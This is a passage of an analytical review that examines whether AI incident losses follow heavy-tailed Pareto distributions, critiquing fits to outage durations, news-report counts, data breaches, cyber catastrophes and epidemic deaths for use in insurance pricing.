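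Other recent work draws on legal and regulatory records. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' filings, incident databases and federal lawsuits, which found that most insurers have not stated a position on AI losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Counts like these can show which harms are common, but fitting a tail requires a loss amount for each case.

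Some models fill the gap with assumed amounts. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses documented cyber and software losses to check that its range of severities is plausible, and explicitly does not estimate real claim rates from them. Those losses show that billion-dollar losses can happen, but not how much rarer they are than million-dollar ones. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) includes a scenario in which fines and judgments are assumed to cost between $4,000 and $14,000, which rules out a heavy tail. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, suggests gamma, lognormal and generalized Pareto severities, but uses "severity" to mean the cost of serving a subscriber's request.

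Even a borrowed distribution is easy to misuse. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized AI platform about $10,000 a year. They use $31,591 as the expected damages per case, but that figure is an average on a logarithmic scale. They put the value two standard deviations higher at $2.9 million. If damages are lognormal, these figures imply a sigma of about 2.3 and an ordinary average of about $406,000, which would make the expected annual cost 13 times their estimate.

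### A fit to outage durations

Of the two attempts, sacredloopjason's blog post *criticality and cascade* comes closer to measuring harm. sacredloopjason took outage durations from the public status pages of OpenAI and Anthropic, chose thresholds by the method of Clauset and colleagues, and compared several tail distributions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score on which lower is better and each extra parameter adds two points.

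| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outages analyzed | 23 | 50 |
| Threshold (minutes) | 20 | 104 |
| Outages in the tail | 21 | 23 |
| Reported exponent | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| AIC, power law | 251.2 | 305.7 |
| AIC, lognormal | 256.1 | 319.4 |
| AIC, exponential | 265.8 | 342.7 |

The exponents are density exponents, because they reproduce the reported power-law scores only when read that way. The tail indices are therefore 0.66 (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 0.9) and 1.02 (roughly 0.6 to 1.4).

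The power law's apparent win over the lognormal is a mistake. A lognormal fitted above the same threshold can approximate a Pareto as closely as desired, so it should score at most two points worse, the penalty for its extra parameter, but the reported gaps are 4.9 and 13.7. The blogger probably fitted an ordinary lognormal, which wastes probability on durations below the threshold. If so, correcting the published scores gives the lognormal about 250 and 307, compared with 251 and 306 for the power law, so the two models are practically tied.

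The exponential fits clearly worse, even if it had the same handicap. These outages therefore seem to have a tail heavier than exponential, although samples of 21 and 23 are too small to show much more. sacredloopjason acknowledges that the samples are small and that duration doesn't reflect how many users an outage affected. A long outage of a minor feature may also do less harm than a short one that disables a hospital's software.

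### RiskNet and the number of reports per incident

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger dataset in *RiskNet*. They searched several hundred million news items and kept 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents, about two-thirds of them from a commercial collection of Chinese news. Their software grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents, with an average of 4.87 reports each. A single report covers each of 16,197 incidents (29.8%), and the largest incident has 151 reports.

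Zhang and colleagues drew a Zipf plot of the number of reports per incident. They describe its tail as approximately straight, which they take to indicate power-law behavior, and give an exponent of about 2.53. They don't say how they fitted the exponent, where the tail starts, or whether 2.53 is the tail index or the density exponent. The value appears as a label on a plot of the survival function, which suggests a tail index, but some fitting software reports the density exponent even on such plots. If 2.53 is the density exponent, the tail index is 1.53 and the variance is infinite. They report no standard error, goodness-of-fit test or comparison with other distributions.

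The counts published by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. About 1,900 incidents (3.5%) have more than 20 reports, so the Zipf plot's average slope is about −1.3 between 2 and 21 reports. If only one incident reaches 151 reports, the average slope from 21 to 151 is about −3.8. A Pareto tail starting at 21 reports with an index of 2.53 would put about 13 incidents at or above 151, and the largest would typically have about 400 reports. With an index of 1.53, about 93 incidents would reach 151, and the largest would typically have about 2,900 reports. Zhang and colleagues do call the distribution "truncated", which fits these numbers better than a pure power law.

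A lognormal would have been an obvious alternative to test. With the same mean and standard deviation as the data, it predicts that 3.7% of incidents have more than 20 reports, close to the actual 3.5%. But it also predicts about 16 incidents with more than 151 reports, so something seems to be limiting the largest groups.

### How the grouping method shapes the tail

The limit probably comes from the grouping method. For each report, the software retrieves the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details, such as the people and AI systems involved. A classifier then links the report to the candidates that appear to describe the same incident. A report can join a group only if it is linked to every report already there.

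If the two lists of candidates are the same, each report can be linked to at most 150 others, and no group can exceed 151 reports. The limit could be as high as 301 for reports whose two lists don't overlap, but the largest group has exactly 151, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 because incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 to 50 reports. That data came from much smaller, curated databases, so it is a poor guide to how many reports a major incident might have in this collection.

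Requiring every pair of reports to be linked also tends to split large incidents. In tests, the classifier found 82% of true links. If its errors were independent, it would link all ten pairs in a five-report incident only 14% of the time, and all 45 pairs in a ten-report incident about once in 7,000. The errors are surely not independent, so splitting is less common than these figures suggest, but the method still divided 351 test incidents into 476 groups. Only 51% of the links it predicted were correct, so some groups may also contain unrelated reports.

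A looser rule causes the opposite problem. When Zhang and colleagues allowed reports to join a group through a chain of links, one group grew to more than 260,000 reports. Their stricter rule is clearly better for identifying incidents, and it reduces the largest group to 151 reports. But a change that large can also change the exponent, so the exponent depends on the grouping software as well as the news. Repeating the grouping with 75 and 300 candidates per list would show how much of the tail depends on this setting.

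### When press attention could stand in for severity

Zhang and colleagues interpret the tail as a sign that a few incidents attract disproportionate attention, and they don't claim that harm follows the same law. Others could easily infer that it does, but they would need to justify that inference.

Suppose the number of reports, R, grows as severity, X, to some power q. If X has a tail index of alpha, R has an index of alpha / q, by the same rule as for any change of scale. The severity index is therefore q times the index for reports:

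| Value of q | Severity index if the index for reports is 1.53 | Severity index if the index for reports is 2.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

If coverage doubles when harm quadruples, q is 0.5, and whether mean severity is finite depends on which reading of RiskNet's exponent is correct. Nobody seems to have measured q for AI incidents.

Real coverage also depends on things other than harm, such as whether a celebrity was involved. Let R = W × X^q, where W represents these influences and is independent of severity. For a Pareto severity above u and a large number of reports r,

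P(R > r) ≈ E[W^(alpha / q)] × u^alpha × r^(−alpha / q)

The index for reports is still alpha / q if the tail of W is thin enough for the expectation to be finite. If W has a heavier tail than X^q, the most heavily reported incidents are mainly the most newsworthy ones, and the index for reports doesn't measure the tail of harm. Reports could then follow a power law even if severities were thin-tailed.

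An analyst could test the relation between press reports and severity by finding the dollar losses or deaths for a few hundred incidents, selected across the whole range of coverage, and plotting reports against severity on logarithmic axes. The relation would have to hold among the largest incidents. With enough loss or death figures for those incidents, the analyst could fit the severities directly and ignore the press reports.

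### Rising worst cases and shared failures

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the more careful claim that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control extreme risks. It doesn't specify a Pareto distribution or fit any loss data.

Part of the blueprint's evidence is that the worst cases seem to be getting worse. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions followed. These examples are selected, the solar company's losses are alleged, and the settlement amounts are guesses. The refund case was also not the worst AI incident up to 2022, because people had died in incidents involving Tesla and Uber vehicles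 in 2016 and 2018, though those vehicles were not AI agents in the blueprint's sense.

The largest loss can rise without the tail getting heavier. For n losses above a threshold u, it is typically about u × n^(1 / alpha), so it grows if there are more incidents, if every incident becomes more costly, or if alpha falls. Only a fall in alpha makes the tail heavier. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, by the blueprint's own estimate. With an alpha of 1.5, going from 100 to 400 losses above the threshold raises the typical maximum by a factor of 2.5. A fall in alpha from 1.5 to 1.15 would raise it about as much with only 100 losses.

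The blueprint's other argument seems stronger. Three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $1 million. Now suppose three providers each serve 2,700 of these businesses and have a 1% annual chance of a fault that costs every customer $100,000, while the other 1,900 businesses still face independent losses. The expected payment is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is $47 million, and the insurer has about a 3% chance each year of paying at least $270 million.

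That insurer would need far more capital, which is the blueprint's practical point. But its total loss can't exceed $1 billion, and a graph of the possible totals would have a few large steps instead of a straight line. Shared failures are a good reason to expect occasional huge losses, but they don't imply a Pareto tail.

### A tail set by expert judgment

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a way to model AI failures before much data exists. The analyst starts with a distribution for a similar process without AI. Each draw then has a small probability epsilon of coming instead from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a generalized Pareto with a positive xi. The analyst can choose epsilon and xi by "domain-expert judgment" and revise them as data arrive.

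For large delays t, the model's survival function is approximately epsilon × S(t), where S is the survival function of the heavy-tailed part. The expert's choice of xi therefore sets the tail index of the whole model, however small epsilon is. If epsilon is 2% and the generalized Pareto has a scale of 10 minutes, the chance of a delay over 1,000 minutes is about 1 in 130,000 when xi is 0.5 and 1 in 5,000 when xi is 1. An expert would struggle to justify one of these values over the other without data.

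Perrier illustrates the method with a simulated supply chain of forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. AI picking is usually faster but occasionally has a delay drawn from a Pareto distribution. In one version, using AI for picking alone reduced the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 45, while using AI at all three stages raised it to 63. In another version, with a different model of how failures spread, the average was 130 without AI, 166 with AI at one stage and 211 with AI at all three. These results follow from the inputs Perrier chose, so they are not evidence about real AI systems.

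The forecasting stage assumes a tail of rare "extreme" errors, but these are usually smaller than its ordinary errors. The "extreme" errors come from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of 8.

Still, the method is reasonable for a process that produces data quickly. After 5,000 picks, the warehouse would have about 100 observations from the heavy-tailed part, roughly enough to distinguish a xi of 0.5 from 1. An analyst studying catastrophic harm might wait decades for that many observations, and until then the results would depend on the original guess.

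### Does a sudden transition produce a Pareto tail?

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the tail mathematically instead of assuming it. In the model, an AI system stays safe while some control parameter, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, is below a critical value, and jumps to a harmful state above it. The parameter varies randomly, and Perrier concludes that losses have a "Pareto-like" tail.

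Let d be the amount by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the loss Y changes with d.

One of the paper's assumptions is that the loss becomes infinite as d approaches zero, for example Y = d^(−s) for some positive s. Losses above y then occur when d is between 0 and y^(−1 / s). If d has a smooth density f that is positive at zero,

P(Y > y) ≈ f(0) × y^(−1 / s)

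This is a Pareto tail with alpha = 1 / s, and it doesn't require the parameter itself to be heavy-tailed. But the paper's theorem reverses the inequality. It equates P(Y > y) with the probability that d exceeds a quantity that shrinks to zero as y grows. That probability approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all, so every finite loss would be exceeded with at least that chance.

The paper's worked example behaves differently. In it, the system's state grows as the square root of d, so the state is close to zero just above the threshold and nothing becomes infinite. The loss is then Y = d^s, and its tail depends on the distribution of d:

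| Relation between loss and distance | Distribution of the distance d | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Y = d^(−s) | Any smooth density positive at zero | Pareto, alpha = 1 / s |
| Y = d^s | Has a largest possible value | Has a largest possible value |
| Y = d^s | Exponential with mean m | exp(−y^(1 / s) / m), not Pareto |
| Y = d^s | Pareto with index a | Pareto, alpha = a / s |

If the loss is proportional to the state, then s is 0.5, and an exponentially distributed d gives a loss with a tail thinner than exponential. An analyst gets a Pareto tail in this example only by assuming that the control parameter already has one, so the sudden transition doesn't create it.

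The diverging case also implies that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far beyond it. That seems wrong if the parameter is the intensity of an attack, but it makes more sense for cascades. Suppose each failed AI agent causes R further failures on average, with R below 1. A cascade that starts with one failure then has 1 / (1 − R) failures on average. If R varies between systems and has a positive density just below 1, these averages have a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1, up to the limit set by the number of agents. Researchers could test this by measuring how often one agent's failure causes another's, but Perrier identifies no actual parameter and uses no data.

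### Planning for a heavy tail without proof

Even if all these objections are right, one can still argue that insurers and governments should prepare for a heavy tail now, because proof could take decades and a large loss could come first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, and major construction projects and commercial flights stopped until governments intervened. It estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if coverage and investment collapsed in response.

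This argument doesn't require much confidence in the Pareto, so ignoring the Pareto because nobody has proved it would be a serious mistake. In the earlier example of invented losses, the chance of at least one loss above $48 million over the next 100,000 incidents was 25% under the Pareto and about a third of 1% under the lognormal. Someone who gives the Pareto only a 20% chance of being right should put the chance of such a loss at about 5%, which is 16 times the lognormal figure.

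The argument is less useful for deciding how much to spend. If the analyst gives any weight to an uncapped Pareto with an alpha of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and the calculation would justify any expense. Too much caution can also do harm. The blueprint warns that higher capital requirements could make coverage unaffordable.

A stress test avoids this problem. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines stressed loss as the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, with "no probability required". An insurer could ask whether it would survive a fault at its largest model provider that cost every customer $100,000. The answer depends on the insurer's contracts and capital, and the insurer can act on it without knowing alpha. But a decision to prepare for such a fault would not be evidence that losses follow a Pareto law.

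| Claim | Data | Severity measure | Test used | Strength of claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per incident follow a power law (Zhang and colleagues) | 54,386 groups of news reports | None; counts press attention | Line on a Zipf plot, no rivals | Attention is very uneven; no conclusion about harm |
| Outage durations follow a power law (sacredloopjason) | 21 and 23 outages above the thresholds | Minutes of disruption, not harm | AIC against rivals, with a faulty lognormal comparison | Heavier than exponential; Pareto and lognormal about tied |
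| Losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*) | Selected cases and market shares | Dollars, without a loss sample | None | Good reason to expect large shared losses; no tail index |
| AI adds rare, extreme failures (Perrier, on lookalike distributions) | Simulated supply chain | Simulated time or cost | None on real data | A provisional model to revise as data arrive |
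| Sudden transitions produce a Pareto-like tail (Perrier, on threshold crossings) | None | Abstract loss | Mathematical argument | True only if losses diverge at the threshold or the parameter is already Pareto |
| Planning should allow for a heavy tail now | None required | Loss in a stated scenario | Stress test | A reason to prepare; no evidence about the tail |

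## Borrowing a tail from cyber losses, epidemics and other damage

An insurer needs a tail index, alpha, to price AI coverage from a Pareto model, although a stress test can be run without one. There are too few AI losses to estimate alpha, so the insurer's analysts might borrow a value from a longer record, such as data breaches or epidemics. But researchers have retested the best-known of these fits and usually found weaker evidence for the Pareto than the original studies reported.

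### Data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured severity by the number of identities exposed, which reached about 90 million in an attack on the retailer TJX. For losses above 70,000 identities, they used maximum likelihood to estimate a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. A stretched exponential, which has one more parameter than the power law, fit better only when they included smaller losses. They didn't test a lognormal.

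They also offered an explanation based on the sizes of organizations, which roughly follow a Pareto law with an index of 1. The largest losses grew as the 1.3 power of the number of employees, so by the rule for changing scale, the losses have an index of 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77. On this account, the tail comes mainly from how organizations store data rather than how hackers get in, which would make the index a good one to borrow.

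Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different answer with 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to September 2015. They fitted more than 20 distributions to all the breaches, not only the largest, and ran a KS test on each. The lognormal's p-value was 0.21, and all the others were below 0.05. They consider the earlier power law indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal.

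Their published estimates support this. For malicious breaches, the lognormal has a median of about 3,100 records and a sigma of about 3.3. Its slope on a Zipf plot steepens from 0.45 at 70,000 records to 1.04 at 90 million and averages 0.74 over that range, close to Maillart and Sornette's index. But this lognormal has a finite mean of about 680,000 records.

The p-value of 0.21 supports the lognormal less than it seems to. Edwards and colleagues appear to have used the standard KS test, which assumes that mu and sigma were known in advance, not estimated from the same data. With 2,253 breaches, that p-value corresponds to a maximum gap of about 0.022 between the empirical and fitted cumulative distributions, and a test that allowed for the fitting would give a p-value below 0.01. A gap of that size is small for most purposes, but their plot also shows a misfit above 1 million records, the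 range that matters most for applying the tail to AI incidents.

### How the fitted tails handled a breach of 3 billion records

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analyzed 619 breaches worldwide, each involving more than 50,000 records. They fitted a Pareto distribution with a maximum, and its index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They estimated the maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in five years, but warned that a breach at a company such as Facebook, with 1.4 billion users, might one day exceed it.

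A far larger breach soon became public. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, used a record compiled by mid-2018 that includes a hack of 3 billion records. The rate of malicious breaches that Edwards and colleagues estimated implies about 219 in three years, 38 of them above 70,000 records. With those numbers, the earlier fits give very different chances of at least one hack that large:

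| Tail | Chance in three years |
|---|---|
| Lognormal (Edwards and colleagues) | 0.3% |
| Pareto, index of 0.7 (Maillart and Sornette) | 2% |
| Pareto, index of 0.37, no maximum | About 50% |
| Pareto, index of 0.37, maximum of 200 to 300 million | 0 |

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette had strong statistical evidence for their limit, but the record passed it by a factor of more than ten within about three years. This shows how risky it is to estimate a maximum from the largest values seen so far, though one event, picked afterward because it was enormous, can't settle which tail is right.

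The 2019 study also found that the tail for hacks kept getting heavier, as its index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Edwards and colleagues had found no trend in breach sizes. For hacks since 2014, a lognormal and a Pareto with a maximum fit about equally well, and Wheatley and colleagues report that a plain Pareto fit significantly worse (p < 0.01). The evidence against the plain Pareto seems weaker than that. With an index of 0.35, it predicts that about 2.8 of the 167 hacks above 25,000 records would exceed 3 billion. None did, but a plain Pareto with that index would give the same result about 6% of the time.

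An analyst could defend any tail index from 0.3 to 0.7 for data breaches, or a lognormal instead. A breach 1,000 times as large is 126 times rarer with an index of 0.7 but only 11 times rarer with an index of 0.35.

### Converting records to dollars

Insurers pay in dollars, so they also need to know how cost grows with the number of records. The 2019 study cites one analysis in which cost grew as the 0.76 power of breach size, for breaches of up to 100,000 records, and another, which included larger breaches, in which the power was 0.3. Dividing the index for records by the power gives the index for cost:

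| Index for records | Index for cost, power of 0.76 | Index for cost, power of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.17 |

With a tail index of 0.7 for records, the mean cost is infinite under one cost model, while both the mean and the variance are finite under the other. Edwards and colleagues' projections of costs over the next three years also depended heavily on the cost model. The upper end of their range was $179 billion with a flat cost per record and $19.9 billion when cost grew as the 0.76 power of the number of records.

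A record already in dollars would be a better source for the tail. Malavasi and colleagues model dollar losses from cyber incidents and state that the mean loss is typically infinite, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.3 power.

### Cyber catastrophes

A single attack or faulty update can also hit many companies at once, and the industry has seen few very large cases. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied smaller cases to try to learn about large ones. They used Google's Gemini model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a shared cause, and found over 150 events with at least two victims. Four were known catastrophes, including the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit and the faulty CrowdStrike update.

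The severity they fitted is the number of organizations that filed a claim, weighted to adjust for the number of claims in each year's data. They had no reliable figure for total economic losses because claims leave out amounts below the deductible and above the policy limit.

The goodness-of-fit test gave p = 0.524, so it did not reject a power law. With about 150 events in all, data from a lognormal would often pass the same test. The likelihood comparisons favored both a lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off over a pure power law, but neither result was significant. Even the direction of these results is little evidence against a pure power law, because both alternatives can closely approximate one and so should fit at least as well.

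The fitted density exponent, which Henderson and colleagues call alpha, is 1.74. The tail index is therefore 0.74, and the fitted mean is infinite. A mean-excess plot of these counts would not settle toward a stable line. The paper mixes up the two exponents in one calculation. For an event ten times as large, it prints the relative chance as 10^(−1.74) = 0.183, but 10^(−1.74) is 0.018. The printed answer matches the correct exponent, 0.74, so the paper's conclusion that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer still holds.

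To forecast larger events, Henderson and colleagues refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled datasets and averaged the return periods, which are the expected numbers of years between events at least that large:

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 |

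They also list 906 years for an event 1,000 times as large, but the other rows imply at least 1,670 years. The printed figure would fit an event 500 times as large.

The 206-year average is less reassuring than it sounds. Its standard deviation is three times as large, so a few fits with very long return periods must be pulling it up. If the logarithms of the return periods are roughly normal, the median is only about 65 years. Averaging return periods also understates risk. If half the fits gave 20 years and half gave 392, the average would be 206 years, but the average annual chance would be 1 in 38.

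The conversion to dollars adds more uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues value MOVEit at $2 billion and an event with 100 times the victims at $200 billion, which assumes that losses are proportional to victims. But CrowdStrike had the highest estimated loss of the four catastrophes, at $1.7 billion, and ranked third by victims. If losses grow as the 0.8 power of victims, the larger event would cost about $80 billion, and if they grow as the 1.2 power, about $500 billion. The number of insured organizations also limits how many victims the claims data could show, so if MOVEit affected more than 1% of them, the data could not show an event 100 times as large.

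Under the model, an event ten times as costly as MOVEit should occur about once in 28 years, but if MOVEit is valued at $1 billion, the paper's count is nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues answer that 82% of all catastrophic cyber losses came from 1998 to 2004. That may well explain the mismatch, but it also means the risk changed a great deal within three decades, which makes a forecast for the next two centuries hard to defend.

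They conclude that such losses would be catastrophic but in line with those in other kinds of insurance, since several natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost over $100 billion. That comparison is fair for a single event, but an insurer can't set a price from it, because with an index of 0.74 the expected loss depends on the largest event the model allows. Once that limit is high, each tenfold increase in it raises the expected loss by about 80%.

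### Deaths in epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They concluded that the tail is an extremely heavy power law, based partly on a Zipf plot, a mean-excess plot and a maximum-to-sum plot. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, refitted the same death tolls and found that a lognormal could explain all of this evidence.

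Corral looked for the lowest threshold at which each distribution passed a KS test. The Pareto passed only above about 33,000 deaths, which left 43 of the 72 epidemics and gave an alpha of 0.34. A lognormal with a sigma of 3.6 fit all 72, with a p-value of 0.94. In a direct comparison, the Pareto was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. When Corral included smaller ones, the lognormal was significantly better.

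A Pareto law fits the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but lognormal data would produce a similar result. Corral simulated lognormal samples of 72 epidemics, and a Pareto was adequate for the top of every sample, covering the largest 23 values on average.

Alpha also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 at the highest thresholds. A Pareto fitted to Corral's lognormal above the first two thresholds should give about 0.35 and 0.46, very close to his estimates.

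Corral argues that the mean-excess plot couldn't support a power law because the mean excess is infinite when alpha is below 1. The lognormal samples produced similar mean-excess and maximum-to-sum plots. He concludes that a power-law tail is possible but that the data don't establish one, and that other distributions could probably fit as well. He doesn't claim that the lognormal is correct.

The record is incomplete. It has only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics that Corral lists, each with more than 10,000 deaths. His results were similar for the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, but he suspects that the record for this period is about as incomplete as the rest.

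Epidemics are still dangerous. As an exercise, Corral asked what final toll to expect from an epidemic that had already killed 1 million people. The 18 past epidemics of at least that size killed 21 million people on average. The lognormal gave an expected toll of more than 100 million, and a Pareto with an alpha below 1 gave an infinite one.

Theory gives some support to a Pareto tail for epidemic deaths. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average, and a fixed share of those infected die. If R is below 1, the death toll has an exponential tail. If R is above 1, the outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. If R is exactly 1, the toll has a Pareto tail with an alpha of 0.5. Corral suggests that people fight large epidemics until R falls to about 1, which could produce a power law across many epidemics. Henderson and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion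 from a similar reaction to the NotPetya cyberattack, when some companies switched off their computers to avoid infection. They take this as a reason to think a pure power law is too pessimistic. Both could be right, since a reaction that brings R close to 1 still allows very large outbreaks, while one that brings it well below 1 prevents them.

### What must match before an index can carry over

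The most important requirement for borrowing a tail is that the same process makes some incidents much larger than others in both records. A similar alpha isn't evidence of this. Corral's Pareto fit for epidemics gave 0.34 and the 2019 fit for hacks gave 0.35, though epidemics and data theft have little in common. An analyst has to identify what generates the tail in the older record and then show that AI incidents grow in the same way.

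Severity must also be in the same unit for both kinds of incident, or the analyst must have measured how one unit grows with the other among large incidents. The breach costs are an example of the error that can result when neither condition is met.

The two records also need similar rules for which incidents they include. Otherwise, selective reporting can give them different indices even if the harms have the same tail. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette left out almost 40% of the breaches in their data because their sizes were unknown. This doesn't distort the tail if the missing breaches were small, but it could if many were large.

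Finally, the two kinds of damage need similar upper limits, especially if alpha is below 1. For example, suppose breaches above 25,000 records follow a Pareto law with an alpha of 0.35, and any breach larger than the limit is counted as exactly at the limit. With a limit of 10 billion records, the average breach above the threshold is about 168 million records. For a company that holds only 10 million records, which is then the limit, the average is about 1.9 million. The first average is about 90 times the second.

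### AI-enabled intrusion

Borrowing a tail is easiest to justify when an attacker uses AI to break into an organization and steal data. The harm is the same as in earlier breaches, and analysts can count it in the same unit. The upper limit is also the same, because an attacker can't steal more records than the victim holds. American states require companies to disclose many breaches whether or not the attacker used AI.

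Maillart and Sornette's explanation would also carry over if AI only made attacks more frequent, because more attacks would bring more large breaches without changing alpha. But AI could also change which organizations attackers choose, and that could change alpha a lot. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that the chance of a breach grows roughly as the 0.6 power of a company's market value, and the size of its largest breaches as the 0.66 power. If company sizes have a Pareto index of 1 and breach sizes follow the 0.66 power, the breaches have an index of (1 − 0.6) / 0.66, or 0.61. If AI attacks hit companies of every size equally often, the index would be 1 / 0.66, or 1.5. Small breaches would become much more common, and the mean would become finite.

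How breaches are recorded could also bias the tail index. A disclosure may give the number of stolen records without mentioning AI, and investigators probably look harder for AI's role in large breaches. A list of known AI-enabled breaches would then overrepresent large ones, and its estimated tail index would be too low.

Analysts can test the match before they have enough data for a full tail fit. They could compare the sizes of AI-enabled breaches above 25,000 records with those of other hacks from the same years and database. With 20 such breaches and an index of 1.5, the standard error would be about 0.34, so analysts would probably detect the difference from 0.35. With an index of 0.61, the difference would be less than two standard errors and easy to miss.

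There is some reason to expect AI-related breaches to resemble other breaches. Malavasi and colleagues found that sorting cyber incidents by type hardly improved forecasts of their dollar losses, and often did no better than sorting them at random, though they caution that their tests may have had low power. An index from 2007 would already be out of date, so until someone makes the comparison for AI, it seems reasonable to use recent breaches as a provisional guide to the number of records stolen, with tail indices from 0.3 to 0.7 and a lognormal as an alternative.

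The match is weaker for an attack that spreads through shared software. Henderson and colleagues have the most relevant data, but their index is for the number of insured organizations that filed claims, so it can't be applied directly to stolen records or dollar losses.

### Chatbot harm

Harm to chatbot users meets almost none of the requirements. For example, when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the harm doesn't normally spread to other users, so the branching process behind epidemics has no obvious counterpart. The chatbot also doesn't draw on a stored pool of victims, as a hacker does with a database.

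Suppose a faulty chatbot update exposes 1 million vulnerable users, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 10 deaths, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million. Applying the epidemic index of 0.34 above 10 deaths would instead imply that 69% of incidents with at least 10 deaths have at least 30. Tolls could still vary widely between faults, because some products have far more users than others and some faults are more dangerous. But that variation depends on chatbots and their users, and it can't be measured from data on past epidemics or data theft.

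The records differ just as much. A company may have a legal duty to report stolen data, while a death linked to a chatbot usually becomes public only if a family, a lawyer or a journalist makes the connection. If a database counts each fault, rather than each affected user, as one incident, a single incident's toll could reach the hundreds, but someone would have to find all the victims. An analyst would do better to count the users exposed and harmed by each known fault than to start from a tail index estimated for epidemics or breaches, even if the count covers only a dozen faults.
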